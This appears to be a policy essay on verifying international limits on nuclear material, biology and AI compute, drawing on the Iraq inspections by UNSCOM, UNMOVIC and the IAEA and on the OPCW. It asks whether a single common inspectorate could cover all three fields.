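Most writing on AI verification borrows from nuclear history. The 43 works Hatz reviewed justify the comparison by the two technologies' mix of civilian and military uses and by the scale of the possible harm. They also tend to list the same differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead it, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, shows which policies would not transfer, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they are not evidence that AI resembles nuclear technology. Because she searched only for works that use the nuclear precedent, her review also cannot show whether biology would be a better guide.

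Baker makes a more specific claim, which covers only rules on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, with compliance checked by mechanisms built into those chips. He lists the pressures that shaped nuclear negotiations and looks for a precedent for each one that might block an AI agreement. He concludes that preparation could reduce the main foreseeable problems to levels that states have already managed in nuclear arms control.

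- Secrecy. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, inspectors counted warheads beneath a soft cover that hid their design.
- Cost. Baker's rough calculations put inspections of AI data centres at or below the cost that states accept for nuclear inspections, provided that ordinary consumer chips offer no way round the rules.
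- Law and custom. IAEA inspections began in the 1960s with research reactors, then extended to all declared plants, and in the 1990s to undeclared ones. Inspections without notice would at first have seemed an intolerable breach of sovereignty.

Engineers would have to develop chip inspection methods that protect secrets, resist tampering and are affordable. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend quickly. This recommendation comes from the IAEA's failure in Iraq. The negotiators of the original safeguards assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plant and that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle. Correcting the mistake took years because each state had to consent.

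The nuclear record is encouraging. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type: safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the American-Russian inspections of deployed weapons, and the network that detects nuclear tests. He adds that few states are known to have tried to cheat against these systems, so the systems have rarely been tested. New START expired in February 2026, ending one of the systems on which his case relies.

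His method has a gap, though, because no nuclear regime had to solve the hardest version of every problem at once. He calls a problem manageable if some nuclear system succeeded despite facing one at least as hard, but the systems differ from problem to problem. The superpowers' missile treaties are his precedent for secrecy, and civilian safeguards are his precedent for cost.

Baker acknowledges differences that the precedents do not cover. Inspectors have never had to judge compliance from limited access to source code, hardware or models. Nuclear agreements also work without showing inspectors much of the valuable research behind a weapon or a reactor, while inspectors checking AI may need to see some of it. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first preparation, and in late 2025 chips that could resist covert tampering by a state were still years away.

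### Daley's feedback loop

A computing cluster has more varied uses than a reactor, which makes electricity and a few by-products. The same cluster can serve a search engine, a university, an intelligence agency and an army in one week. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore puts the large clusters that train leading models "uneasily between" fixed missiles and biotechnology. Like missile silos, these clusters are large and stay in one place. They are also industrial sites that use a great deal of power and depend on a narrow supply chain. But an inspector who asks for chip inventories, utilisation and network traffic to check one training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

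Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, tests this on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare training runs above a set size in advance and allow monitoring, but neither would have to stop them. He assumes that both want warning of the other's progress more than they want to hide their own. A government that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to sign.

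Even between willing parties, he argues, better monitoring can make agreement less likely. Software that detects a prohibited run can also find patterns in harmless data. A series of plain compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools. The inspected state would foresee this and offer less data. Its rival would then be less sure of compliance and ask for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard.

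The test-ban talks of 1963 show how political such a standard can be. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check whether tremors were earthquakes or underground tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number was based on seismology. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Better monitoring makes agreement easier if it reduces the access needed to deter cheating by more than it reduces the access the inspected state can safely allow, and harder if it does the reverse. Suppose that, on a scale of access from 0 to 100, deterring cheating takes 40 and the inspected state can safely allow 60, which leaves 20 points of room for agreement. Better analysis might reduce the access needed to 30. If it also let the rival infer so much more that the safe limit fell to 25, no agreement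 would be possible. If the safe limit fell only to 55, the room for agreement would grow to 25 points.

Daley offers no measurements that would settle which is more likely for AI. Swipe samples helped in nuclear verification because they can expose illicit enrichment while revealing little else about the country. A monitor that collects only what it takes to answer one narrow question is therefore safer than one that collects everything, even if inspectors promise to ignore most of it. Daley uses "filterability" for the requirement that the inspected state be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. He cites a method that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he regards its success against a determined state as conjecture.

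### Chips, training runs and weights

A register of chips is the part of AI verification most like nuclear accounting. It lists locations, types and serial numbers, which don't show what the chips compute, so Baker's precedents for disclosing sensitive sites apply fairly well. A register would still show a rival how much computing power a government could turn to military use. West Germany's reasoning in 1967 may apply, since a state that lets a rival count its chips gives that rival less reason to fear a hidden build-up. This would appeal much more to governments that mainly fear surprise, as in Daley's example, than to one that hoped to win by surprise.

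Whether training runs are closer to nuclear technology or to biology depends on the compute limit. At 10²⁷ operations, only a few very large sites could break the limit quickly, so inspectors could watch visible industrial plants, as they do in the nuclear case. At 10²⁴ operations, thousands of ordinary-looking buildings could hold enough chips, and inspection would resemble the search for a secret fermenter. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit also becomes less like the nuclear case and more like the biological one. Vaynman and Volpe's data include similar shifts, such as biotechnology becoming harder to control as its uses spread after 1953. Daley accepts verification of computing power only for the near term.

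Model weights are closer to biology because they are so easy to copy. Baker's conclusion does not extend to them because it covers only training on specialised chips. Fujimoto and Benz's main objection to the nuclear comparison also applies most strongly to weights. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but nobody has an equivalent test that detects the harm a model could do before it happens. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) considers having models "identify themselves", as physical markers do in conventional arms control, but warns that someone could manipulate a digital identity.

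For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. *The GPT Dilemma* suggests a related limit on combining AI models with missiles and other weapons platforms, which would give inspectors a physical object to examine. Verifying rules on conduct requires much less access to secrets, but other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

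## Iraq, 1991–2007: inspectors for several weapons at once

No organisation has ever had a mandate to verify limits on nuclear material, biology and AI together. The nearest precedent is the inspection of Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, when international inspectors searched for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and for missiles with a range above 150 km. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) covered biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, while the director general of the IAEA covered nuclear weapons through a unit called the Iraq Action Team. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which it closed in 2007.

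### Why the nuclear work stayed with the IAEA

When the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, the IAEA was the only international inspectorate for any of these weapons. The BWC had no inspectors, governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no worldwide treaty covered missiles, so UNSCOM had to develop its own procedures. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), it drew on IAEA practice, trial inspections that governments had run to prepare for the chemical treaty, and UN investigations of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war.

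The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's director general personally, rather than to the agency as an institution. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, gives the reasons in an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The agency answers to a board and a general conference of its member states, and neither could easily direct coercive inspections. The search would also touch on bomb design, which ordinary safeguards don't cover and which is dangerous knowledge to spread. The director general's Action Team worked outside the agency's safeguards department, and he reported its findings to the Council.

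The Council divided the expertise by type of weapon but gave UNSCOM alone the power to designate undeclared sites. The Action Team could enter only sites that Iraq had declared or UNSCOM had designated. Ekéus attributes this rule to concern for Iraqi sovereignty. Entering an undeclared site was a political decision, and the Council wanted its own body to be responsible for it.

### What the inspectors shared

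UNSCOM and the IAEA had the same rights to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy records, interview staff, take aerial photographs, and take samples out of the country. Iraq accepted these terms in May 1991 under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of force. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, calls the result the most intrusive international inspection regime ever implemented.

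The two bodies also shared transport and a base. Inspectors assembled in Bahrain and flew into Iraq on borrowed military aircraft. From 1994 they worked out of a monitoring centre in a former Baghdad hotel, where staff watched factories through remote cameras. The United States lent a U-2 reconnaissance plane, and UNSCOM chose what it photographed. Document searches and interviews became more important after August 1995, when Iraq admitted that it had hidden evidence from the inspectors.

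From 1996 a joint UNSCOM–IAEA unit tracked imports of dual-use goods. The supplier country reported each shipment, Iraq reported each purchase, and inspectors checked the equipment when it arrived and again after installation. The same procedure worked for a fermenter and a machine tool because it established only that an item was where Iraq said it was. Iraq welcomed the system because it allowed legitimate imports to continue.

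Mixed inspection teams were useful because Iraq's weapons programmes shared factories and suppliers. About 30 facilities contributed to the biological programme, and several of them also worked on missiles or chemical weapons. An inspector could overlook equipment that mattered to a colleague with a different speciality. UNSCOM ran some joint inspections, and UNMOVIC made them a permanent part of its organisation. Rosenberg (2004) reports in *Enforcing WMD Treaties* that mixed teams sometimes made unexpected discoveries.

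Most inspections still needed only one kind of expert. In the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, Trevor Findlay, who directed a treaty compliance centre at Carleton University, reports that UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in 111 days in 2002 and 2003: 219 by missile teams, 205 by biological teams, 161 by chemical teams and 146 by mixed teams. Specialists in a single field did 80% of them. The IAEA carried out another 237 nuclear inspections, and the two organisations linked their databases so that analysts could look for connections.

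### What stayed separate

Inspectors used different methods for each type of weapon. Nuclear inspectors drove more than 8,000 km with radiation detectors and sampled Iraq's main rivers for traces of nuclear work. Missile inspectors watched engine tests and flights, tagged parts, and checked each missile's range against the 150 km limit. Chemical inspectors carried portable detectors, which also reacted to ordinary industrial chemicals.

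The biological inspectors had the least to measure. Some samples they took in the early 1990s contained disinfectants that the laboratories of the time could not overcome. Years later, with better methods, the same samples tested positive for the strain of anthrax bacteria that Iraq had used in its weapons. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* therefore recommends storing samples for 15 years. It also says the remote cameras were more useful at missile sites than at biological ones, partly because Iraq often stopped using a machine once a camera was pointing at it.

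Sample analysis was a weak point under UNSCOM. It sent samples to government laboratories in supporting countries, in several cases to only one laboratory. It did not share samples with Iraq and usually kept none for reference, so any dispute with Iraq over a result was hard to settle. UNMOVIC contracted 11 laboratories around the world and required at least two of them to analyse each sample independently. It gave Iraq one portion of each sample and kept another. Trust in the results therefore depended less on any single government's reputation.

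Expert judgement was the hardest thing for the inspection teams to share. Few people know how to mass-produce a biological or chemical weapon, and they come from very few countries. A missile engineer can learn to recognise a suspicious fermenter but cannot judge whether its records are plausible. The final assessments were also separate, with the head of UNSCOM, and later of UNMOVIC, reporting to the Security Council on biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, and the IAEA's director general reporting on nuclear weapons.

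### Staff, money and coordination

UNMOVIC's history and Findlay's articles give the following figures. The inspectors on UNMOVIC's roster had other jobs and could be called up when needed.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | About a dozen in 1991, just over 60 in 1998 | 75 professional staff in February 2003, about 60 staff after the withdrawal from Iraq |
| In Iraq | Up to 100 at the Baghdad centre in 1998 | More than 200 in February 2003 |
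| Inspectors available | An estimated 3,000 took part over eight years | A trained roster of 350 to 383 |
| Employer | Mostly lent and paid by governments | The United Nations |
| Cost | Nearly $120 million by October 1996, plus staff and equipment that governments lent | About $12 million a year after the withdrawal |

UNSCOM had no regular budget. Donations and frozen Iraqi assets funded it until late 1996, when it began to receive 0.8% of the revenue from Iraq's permitted oil sales. Its successor, UNMOVIC, also received this income.

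Terence Taylor, a former UNSCOM commissioner and chief inspector, argues in *Building on the Experience* (2004) that one of the most important lessons from Iraq is that inspectors of different weapons need to coordinate better. He criticises the "parallel, and sometimes competing, hierarchies" and wants a single head for any future operation of this kind, drawing on the skills of the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the chemical treaty.

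UNMOVIC's own account supports the criticism. Under UNSCOM, teams from different disciplines sometimes arrived at the same site at the same time. A team might arrive at what it thought was a new site and learn that colleagues inspected it regularly. A common head was not enough to prevent these overlaps, since UNSCOM's biological, chemical and missile teams already had one, its executive chairman. UNMOVIC responded by putting all its field planning in one division, though it was in Iraq too briefly to show whether that worked. It also separated field work from analysis, and the two branches then competed for the same few experienced people.

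Rosenberg describes the relationship between the organisations more favourably than Taylor does. She reports that UNMOVIC and the IAEA worked well together, planned missions jointly and often borrowed each other's inspectors, although neither was in charge of the other. Both may be right, since Taylor wrote mainly from experience of the 1990s and Rosenberg wrote about 2002–03.

### What each discipline found and missed

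| | Found by inspectors | Learned late | Learned after the 2003 invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Several secret methods of enriching uranium, and attempts to separate plutonium | A plan to make a quick bomb from safeguarded fuel, unknown until 1995 | No revived programme |
| Chemical | Large stocks, mostly destroyed by the end of 1994 | The scale of production of VX, a nerve agent | No new stocks, but thousands of old shells |
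| Biological | Signs of a weapons programme, and the production plant at Al Hakam | Filled bombs and warheads | No stocks, but an undeclared place where Iraq had destroyed bulk agent |
| Missiles | Hidden projects in the 1990s, and missiles above the range limit in 2003 | How far Iraq could make its own engines | Prohibited work between 1999 and 2002, while inspectors were away |

The nuclear team quickly uncovered the enrichment programme that earlier safeguards inspections had missed. In June 1991 a human source helped explain large, saucer-shaped objects that had puzzled American intelligence analysts. They were magnets for calutrons, machines that use an old and almost forgotten method of separating uranium isotopes in a magnetic field. Iraq had described the plant that housed this work as a testing centre for electrical transformers.

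The biological team took longer. UNSCOM gave it fewer resources at first because Iraq had declared missiles and chemical weapons that needed destroying, but no biological weapons. Iraq said only ten scientists had worked on defensive research. The inspectors noticed that the list had senior officials and technicians but hardly anyone in between, and they eventually identified more than 150 people. Iraq said its Al Hakam plant made a bacterial pesticide, but the plant's dryer could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and the right size to inhale. The inspectors used these details and the growth media records to build a case that Iraq partly conceded in July 1995.

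Hussein Kamel's defection a month later exposed gaps in all four fields. Iraq led the inspectors to a large store of documents at his farm, presumably because it had decided it could no longer hide them. In *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview with Arms Control Today, Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA and then headed UNMOVIC, said the documents revealed the filled biological weapons and the plan for a quick nuclear bomb but did not lead anyone to a hidden weapon. In his view, UNSCOM had hardly ever found a weapon that Iraq had really concealed.

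Rosenberg's evidence is more favourable. An Iraqi letter written just after the defection listed the projects Iraq was still hiding and warned that Kamel might reveal them. UNSCOM found and destroyed everything on the list between 1995 and 1998. The two accounts are compatible, because Blix was talking about finished weapons and the letter was mainly about projects and equipment. But the inspectors' success after 1995 owed a good deal to the defector.

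The difference between the disciplines was clearest in early 2003, when inspectors in every field had nearly the same access. Findlay reports that the IAEA essentially closed the nuclear file and found that Iraq had no significant nuclear capability left. Blix listed at least 100 questions Iraq had not answered, many about anthrax and VX. Iraq's weapon-grade material had left the country years earlier, and a new programme would have needed large plants. But Iraq had destroyed its biological agents without witnesses, so no inspection could show how much there had been.

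American officials took the unanswered questions as signs of hidden weapons, although Blix had repeatedly warned against equating "not accounted for" with "existing". The Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,400 staff, found none of the stocks that Washington had described. But the New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had recovered about 5,000 chemical munitions, all made before 1991. Most were corroded and useless for their original purpose, but some injured the soldiers who handled them. The inspectors had been right that Iraq had no active programme, even though some old shells remained.

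UNMOVIC and Ekéus both credit the inspections with deterring Iraq from restarting its weapons programs. The missile record is the best evidence, since Iraq stopped its hidden missile projects once monitoring was fully working and resumed prohibited work after the inspectors had left. But economic sanctions lasted throughout, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the inspections. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group until January 2004, said Iraqi officials repeatedly mentioned the effects of the sanctions.

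### How far the case carries over

The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq just after it had lost a war, and backed them with sanctions and sometimes air strikes. UNMOVIC says that the power to go anywhere at any time is "unlikely to be a blue print" for later inspections. The joint import system also needed unusual conditions, because supplier governments were already watching what they sold to Iraq. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with Libya and South Africa, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in, and where inspections went ahead without incident.

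The task was also unusual in size. UNMOVIC had 200 people in the field to cover one country of about 25 million, and before the invasion they had inspected only seven sites in its southern third. A body responsible for many countries would need a far larger staff to work at that intensity.

These powers did not solve the disclosure problem. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspections had ended the previous month, when UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff shortly before American and British air strikes. Damage to one inspectorate's reputation can therefore cause its partner to lose access too. UNMOVIC tried to repair the damage by paying its own inspectors and accepting intelligence from governments without giving any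 back.

The inspectors' working methods carry over to other settings better than their powers do. Inspectors can share aircraft, training and a database, split samples, and send mixed teams to sites with several kinds of equipment in a state that has not been defeated, as long as it lets them in.

### Proposals to keep the inspectors

Several people familiar with its work wanted to make UNMOVIC permanent. Rosenberg proposed a commission of 30 to 35 experts and fewer than 20 support staff, with the roster in reserve. It would concentrate on biological weapons and missiles, which had no inspectorate. It could carry out inspections ordered by the Security Council and voluntary ones for states that wanted to answer an accusation. Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, also preferred a small core, though he noted that a Canadian member of UNMOVIC's advisory board had estimated that it would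 need 276 people.

Findlay proposed that the OPCW and the IAEA supply their own inspectors, as the Action Team had done, rather than be absorbed into the commission, which would keep only enough nuclear and chemical expertise to work with them. The OPCW had not existed when UNSCOM began, but by 2004 it could do the chemical work itself. Taylor wanted a stronger centre, with one head drawing on the agencies, but only for special cases that the Council referred to it. He warned that this would be no substitute for inspections under the BWC. Ekéus would likewise have left routine checks of nuclear material to the IAEA.

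In 2006 an international commission on weapons of mass destruction, which Blix chaired, recommended a small technical unit under the Security Council to advise it and organise inspections from a roster. On the day the Council voted on closing UNMOVIC, Butler (2007), the last head of UNSCOM, called in The New York Times for a standing UN office. He argued that governments should not base international action on one country's intelligence, because the United States and Britain had done so in 2003 and been wrong.

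All these plans faced serious obstacles. Findlay pointed out that no treaty limited missile ranges, so a permanent missile inspectorate would have had no general rule to enforce. Iraqi oil money would run out, and ordinary UN funding would have given control of the budget to the General Assembly, where many developing countries had other priorities. Above all, the United States could veto any new mandate, and it wanted to close the commission.

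### The closure and what was left

On 29 June 2007 the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate at the request of the United States and Britain. Iraq had no such weapons left to find, its new government wanted the inspections to end, and the commission was still spending Iraqi oil revenue four years after its inspectors had left the country. Fourteen members voted in favour. Russia abstained, complaining that the Council had never received a final finding on Iraq's disarmament. In its last report, UNMOVIC had asked governments to find a way to preserve its expertise, according to UN News' *Iraq*. Governments kept the archive, with the sensitive technical material closed, but disbanded the inspectorate.

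Iraq's nuclear material stayed under ordinary IAEA safeguards. Its chemical weapons became the OPCW's responsibility when Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009. No international inspectorate existed to take over the biological and missile files.

The Secretary-General's mechanism, which remains for biology, is used to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. It grew out of General Assembly resolutions of 1982 and 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. Any member state can ask for an investigation, and the UN keeps lists of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The mechanism has no standing inspectors. It covers only use, so the Secretary-General cannot send a team to a suspected weapons factory. Shortly before UNMOVIC closed, Findlay called the mechanism largely moribund.

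In 2013 the Secretary-General used the mechanism in Syria. The team included staff from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. It took samples from victims and the ground, and confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin against civilians in a suburb of Damascus on 21 August. Its mandate did not allow it to identify the attacker. It could work only because the Syrian government let it in, five days after the attack.

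## Whether the differences rule out a common verification body

Inspectors in Iraq shared aircraft, a base and import records, but specialists in each field judged the evidence. Governments could set up a permanent body for nuclear material, biology and AI that works the same way, or one that integrates them much more or much less. Whether the three technologies are too different for a common body depends on which design governments choose.

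### Four meanings of "common body"

- One set of rules and standards. Separate inspectorates would follow the same procedures, for example on splitting samples, protecting secrets and wording their findings.
- One corps of inspectors. The same people would inspect enrichment plants, vaccine factories and data centres.
- One organisation with separate divisions. Specialists would work in their own departments under one head, one budget and one governing board.
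- Shared services. Separate organisations would use the same satellite images, aircraft, interpreters or secure computers.

The case against a common body has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The objects of verification differ in kind.
2. The object fixes the method.
3. A body's competence lies in its methods.
4. So one body cannot verify all three.

### Do the objects differ in kind?

The differences clearly rule out a common verification body. Uranium has a fixed mass, a bacterial culture grows, and anyone with access can copy a file of model weights. But the differences do not follow the borders between the three domains. Inspectors can count AI chips much as they count fuel assemblies, while checking chips has almost nothing in common with checking weights, though both belong to AI. Even for uranium alone, inspectors count assemblies, weigh powder and gas, and wipe dust off walls.

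If differences this large ruled out a common body, they would also rule out an agency for AI alone, and arguably the IAEA. The argument therefore depends on its other two premises.

### Does the object fix the method?

The final measurement depends largely on what is being verified. A radiation detector can identify plutonium in a drum but not a bacterial strain, and re-running a logged segment of AI training has no equivalent in nuclear or biological verification.

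Inspectors do much of their work before they measure radioactivity. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and assessed how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it needed several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Several of the IAEA's tools, including open-source analysis and voluntary reporting, don't require measuring radioactivity.

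The IAEA's Open Source Information System uses keywords to collect news reports, government publications, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. To cover vaccine plants and data centres, the agency would need new keywords, new tags and analysts who could recognise relevant items. Krawec rates an AI version of the system as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

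States can also volunteer information that their agreements do not require, such as shipping routes, or report more often than once a year. Krawec compares this with the system cards that AI developers publish about their models. She gives an expanded version a middle rating because it would depend on the companies' willingness. The annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are a similar tool, but many parties do not submit them.

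Krawec's third example is the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must submit. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec gives it a low rating because it would need a central authority with the power to make companies report, not because of anything about chips. Citing that rating as evidence against a common body would be circular, because the obstacle is that no such body exists.

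Krawec rated how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how well it would detect cheating. Open sources and voluntary reports give inspectors leads and help them test a state's account, but a government with a secret programme will not voluntarily report its shipments. The tools that transfer most easily mainly help inspectors identify questions, which specialists usually need their own measurements to settle.

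What inspectors must verify depends on the rule as well as the object. If an agreement only forbids the resale of chips, inspectors need to find the chips. If it bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, they also need to know what the chips computed.

### Does competence lie in methods?

Some of the expertise an inspectorate needs is specific to its field. The few people who can judge whether a fermenter's batch records are plausible can seldom also read a power trace from a computer chip. But inspectors also need skills that have little to do with the science, such as negotiating access, documenting who has handled a sample, and keeping secrets. When Findlay considered moving UNMOVIC's work into the United Nations disarmament department in 2004, he thought the department would need a cultural and organisational overhaul before it could handle confidential and weapons-sensitive information.

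An organisation can also employ people with different skills, so the premise limits one inspector more than one organisation. The table applies each premise to each kind of common body.

| | Objects differ in kind | The object fixes the method | Competence lies in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | Rules out common quantities and limits | Rules out one technical manual, but not common procedures | Little effect |
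| One corps of inspectors | Makes training longer | Strong objection to interchangeable inspectors | Strong objection |
| One organisation with divisions | Little effect | Little effect, since each division keeps its methods | Matters if the leaders cannot judge their specialists' work |
| Shared services | Little effect | Applies to laboratories, but hardly to images or transport | Little effect |

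Leadership is a real weakness of a single organisation, because a director who had spent a career on nuclear accounting might undervalue evidence from interviews and purchase orders. UNSCOM at first gave its biological team too few resources, and a permanent body could repeat that mistake in each annual budget.

### One campus, three buildings

Suppose a treaty lets inspectors into a campus with a power reactor, a vaccine plant and a data centre. Two of these are already neighbours in Pennsylvania, where Amazon bought a data centre site next to a nuclear power station in 2024.

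One team could do much of the work. It could compare the site plan with satellite images, check seals, review camera footage, and match deliveries against purchase records. It could also check one building's records against another's. If the data centre's operator declared a load of 30 MW but the campus substation had sent it 45 MW, the difference could power more than 10,000 undeclared H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Nuclear inspectors also need the reactor's energy record to estimate how much plutonium the fuel contains. An operator who understated the reactor's output to hide plutonium would also have to falsify the records of electricity delivered.

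The team could plan its random checks with one formula. If a store should hold N items, and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing that D of them are missing, they must check about

n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/D))

A spent fuel assembly from a large reactor contains roughly 5 kg of plutonium, so two missing assemblies would exceed the significant quantity of 8 kg. To check for a loss of that size in a pond of 1,000 assemblies, inspectors must examine about 776. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, they must check about 300 if the agreement treats a loss of 200 as serious. In a vaccine plant with 400 tagged fermenters, dryers and other machines, they must check 380 if a single missing machine matters.

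The formula is the same in each building, but setting D requires specialist knowledge of how much a violator would need. No value of D makes sense for the vaccine plant's cultures, because someone can take a drop without leaving a gap.

The specialists would therefore have to work separately on the rest.

| | Work that needs a specialist | What "no violation found" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Measuring radiation from the fuel and comparing it with the operating history | Very probably nobody has diverted a significant quantity of the declared fuel |
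| Vaccine plant | Judging whether strains, batch records and capacity fit the stated products | The plant looked like a vaccine plant on the days of the visits |
| Data centre | Re-running logged training and interpreting power measurements | The chips were there and the sampled logs were genuine, but some hidden work was possible |

None of these findings covers undeclared work outside the campus. The data centre's finding does not show whether anyone holds a copy of its model weights elsewhere.

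Separate teams would also limit disclosure. An inspector cleared for the whole campus might learn commercially sensitive details of the vaccine strain and weak points in the defences around the weights, and the owner would probably object to one person knowing both. But a team with only one specialty could miss problems outside its field. A biologist might mistake a room of servers in the vaccine plant for ordinary office equipment, although 17 H100s there would exceed the limit for unmonitored clusters in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A short joint tour followed by separate inspections would reduce both risks.

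### One seal of approval

Suppose the common body then announced that the campus was in compliance. To see how much that would tell a reader, assume that before the inspection there was a 10% chance of a violation in each building. Assume also that inspectors would detect an existing violation with a probability of 95% at the reactor, 50% at the data centre and 20% at the vaccine plant. The figures are only illustrative. If d is the probability of detection and inspectors raise no false alarms, the chance that a violation remains after a clean inspection is

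0.1(1 − d) ÷ [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

After the inspections, the chance of a violation is 0.6% at the reactor, 5% at the data centre and 8% at the vaccine plant. If violations at the three buildings are independent, the chance of one somewhere on the campus falls from 27% to about 13%. A reader who assumed all three inspections were as good as the reactor's would put it below 2%.

A single seal of approval would therefore mislead, and a government might welcome that because it could cite its reactor's good record as evidence that a vaccine plant is compliant, even though inspectors can hardly assess the plant. A scandal at the vaccine plant could also make people doubt sound findings about the reactor.

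The body could avoid much of this by publishing a separate conclusion for each building, as the IAEA does for declared and undeclared material, and by saying what its inspectors would probably have missed. Newspapers and politicians might still reduce the three conclusions to one. That risk is a stronger argument against a common certificate than against a common organisation.

### The OPCW as an intermediate case

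The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already checks weapons stocks and former weapons plants by different methods. It verifies that states destroy their declared weapons by measuring the stock until nothing is left. By the end of August 2025 it had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons, according to UNIDIR (2026). States had also destroyed 74 former weapons plants and converted 23 to peaceful use, and the converted plants can remain open to inspection.

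The OPCW also verifies the chemical industry. Many chemicals that could go into weapons have ordinary commercial uses, so the treaty sorts them into lists by risk and obliges states to declare certain plants and activities. Inspectors then check that the work is peaceful. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) states that the organisation's staff also monitor trade in the listed chemicals. The chemical treaty, like the biological one, has a general purpose criterion, so the OPCW handles a problem close to the biological one as well as one close to the nuclear one.

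OPCW's *Inspectorate Division* describes a single pool of cross-trained inspectors divided into two units. One inspects industry and helps with weapons inspections. The other covers weapons destruction, old and abandoned weapons, and investigations of alleged use. The OPCW recruits analytical chemists, chemical production specialists, and weapons and munitions specialists, according to its job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)*. In 2016, a class of 12 new production and munitions specialists trained together for 13 weeks (OPCW, *new group chemical weapons inspectors finish training and stand ready*, 2016).

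The OPCW is good evidence that one body can combine different methods. It is weaker evidence that one body could also cover biology and AI, because its inspectors mostly share a background in chemistry and the substances they check do not multiply or copy themselves. A thirteen-week course may be enough to teach a chemical engineer to work around munitions, but nobody has shown that a course of that length could teach one to assess an AI training log.

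Syria shows how a clean result on declared stocks can mislead, even in a single field. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria had declared, but over 11 years its staff found numerous gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW back, and its teams visited undeclared sites. In August 2025, the former regime's chemical weapons experts told them about undeclared items at another location. According to OPCW (2026), some of these items could count as chemical weapons, and a team visited the location once Syria could provide for its safety.

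### Who wants an "IAEA for AI"

At an event in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that an agency like the IAEA could oversee AI (The Star, *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*, 2023). He repeated the idea at a summit in India in February 2026, saying the world "may need something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

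In the Financial Times that summer, Altman proposed a forum led by the United States that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The forum would use access to markets and to the most advanced models to get countries and companies to comply. Altman also drew on aviation safety rules and international financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The IAEA, by contrast, is an inspectorate that judges whether a state has kept its promises about nuclear material, and it does not certify companies.

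The heads of the other two leading American developers prefer domestic oversight. Axios reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block the release of a model, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees.

The most detailed plan for an AI inspectorate is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Its technical body would have separate divisions for tracking chips, verifying how operators use them, and controlling research, so even an agency for AI alone would divide its work by what it verifies. The United States and China could each veto its decisions and would keep gathering their own evidence. Scher and colleagues expect that in practice several agreements would share the work, as the IAEA's statute, the NPT and the START treaties do for nuclear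 weapons.

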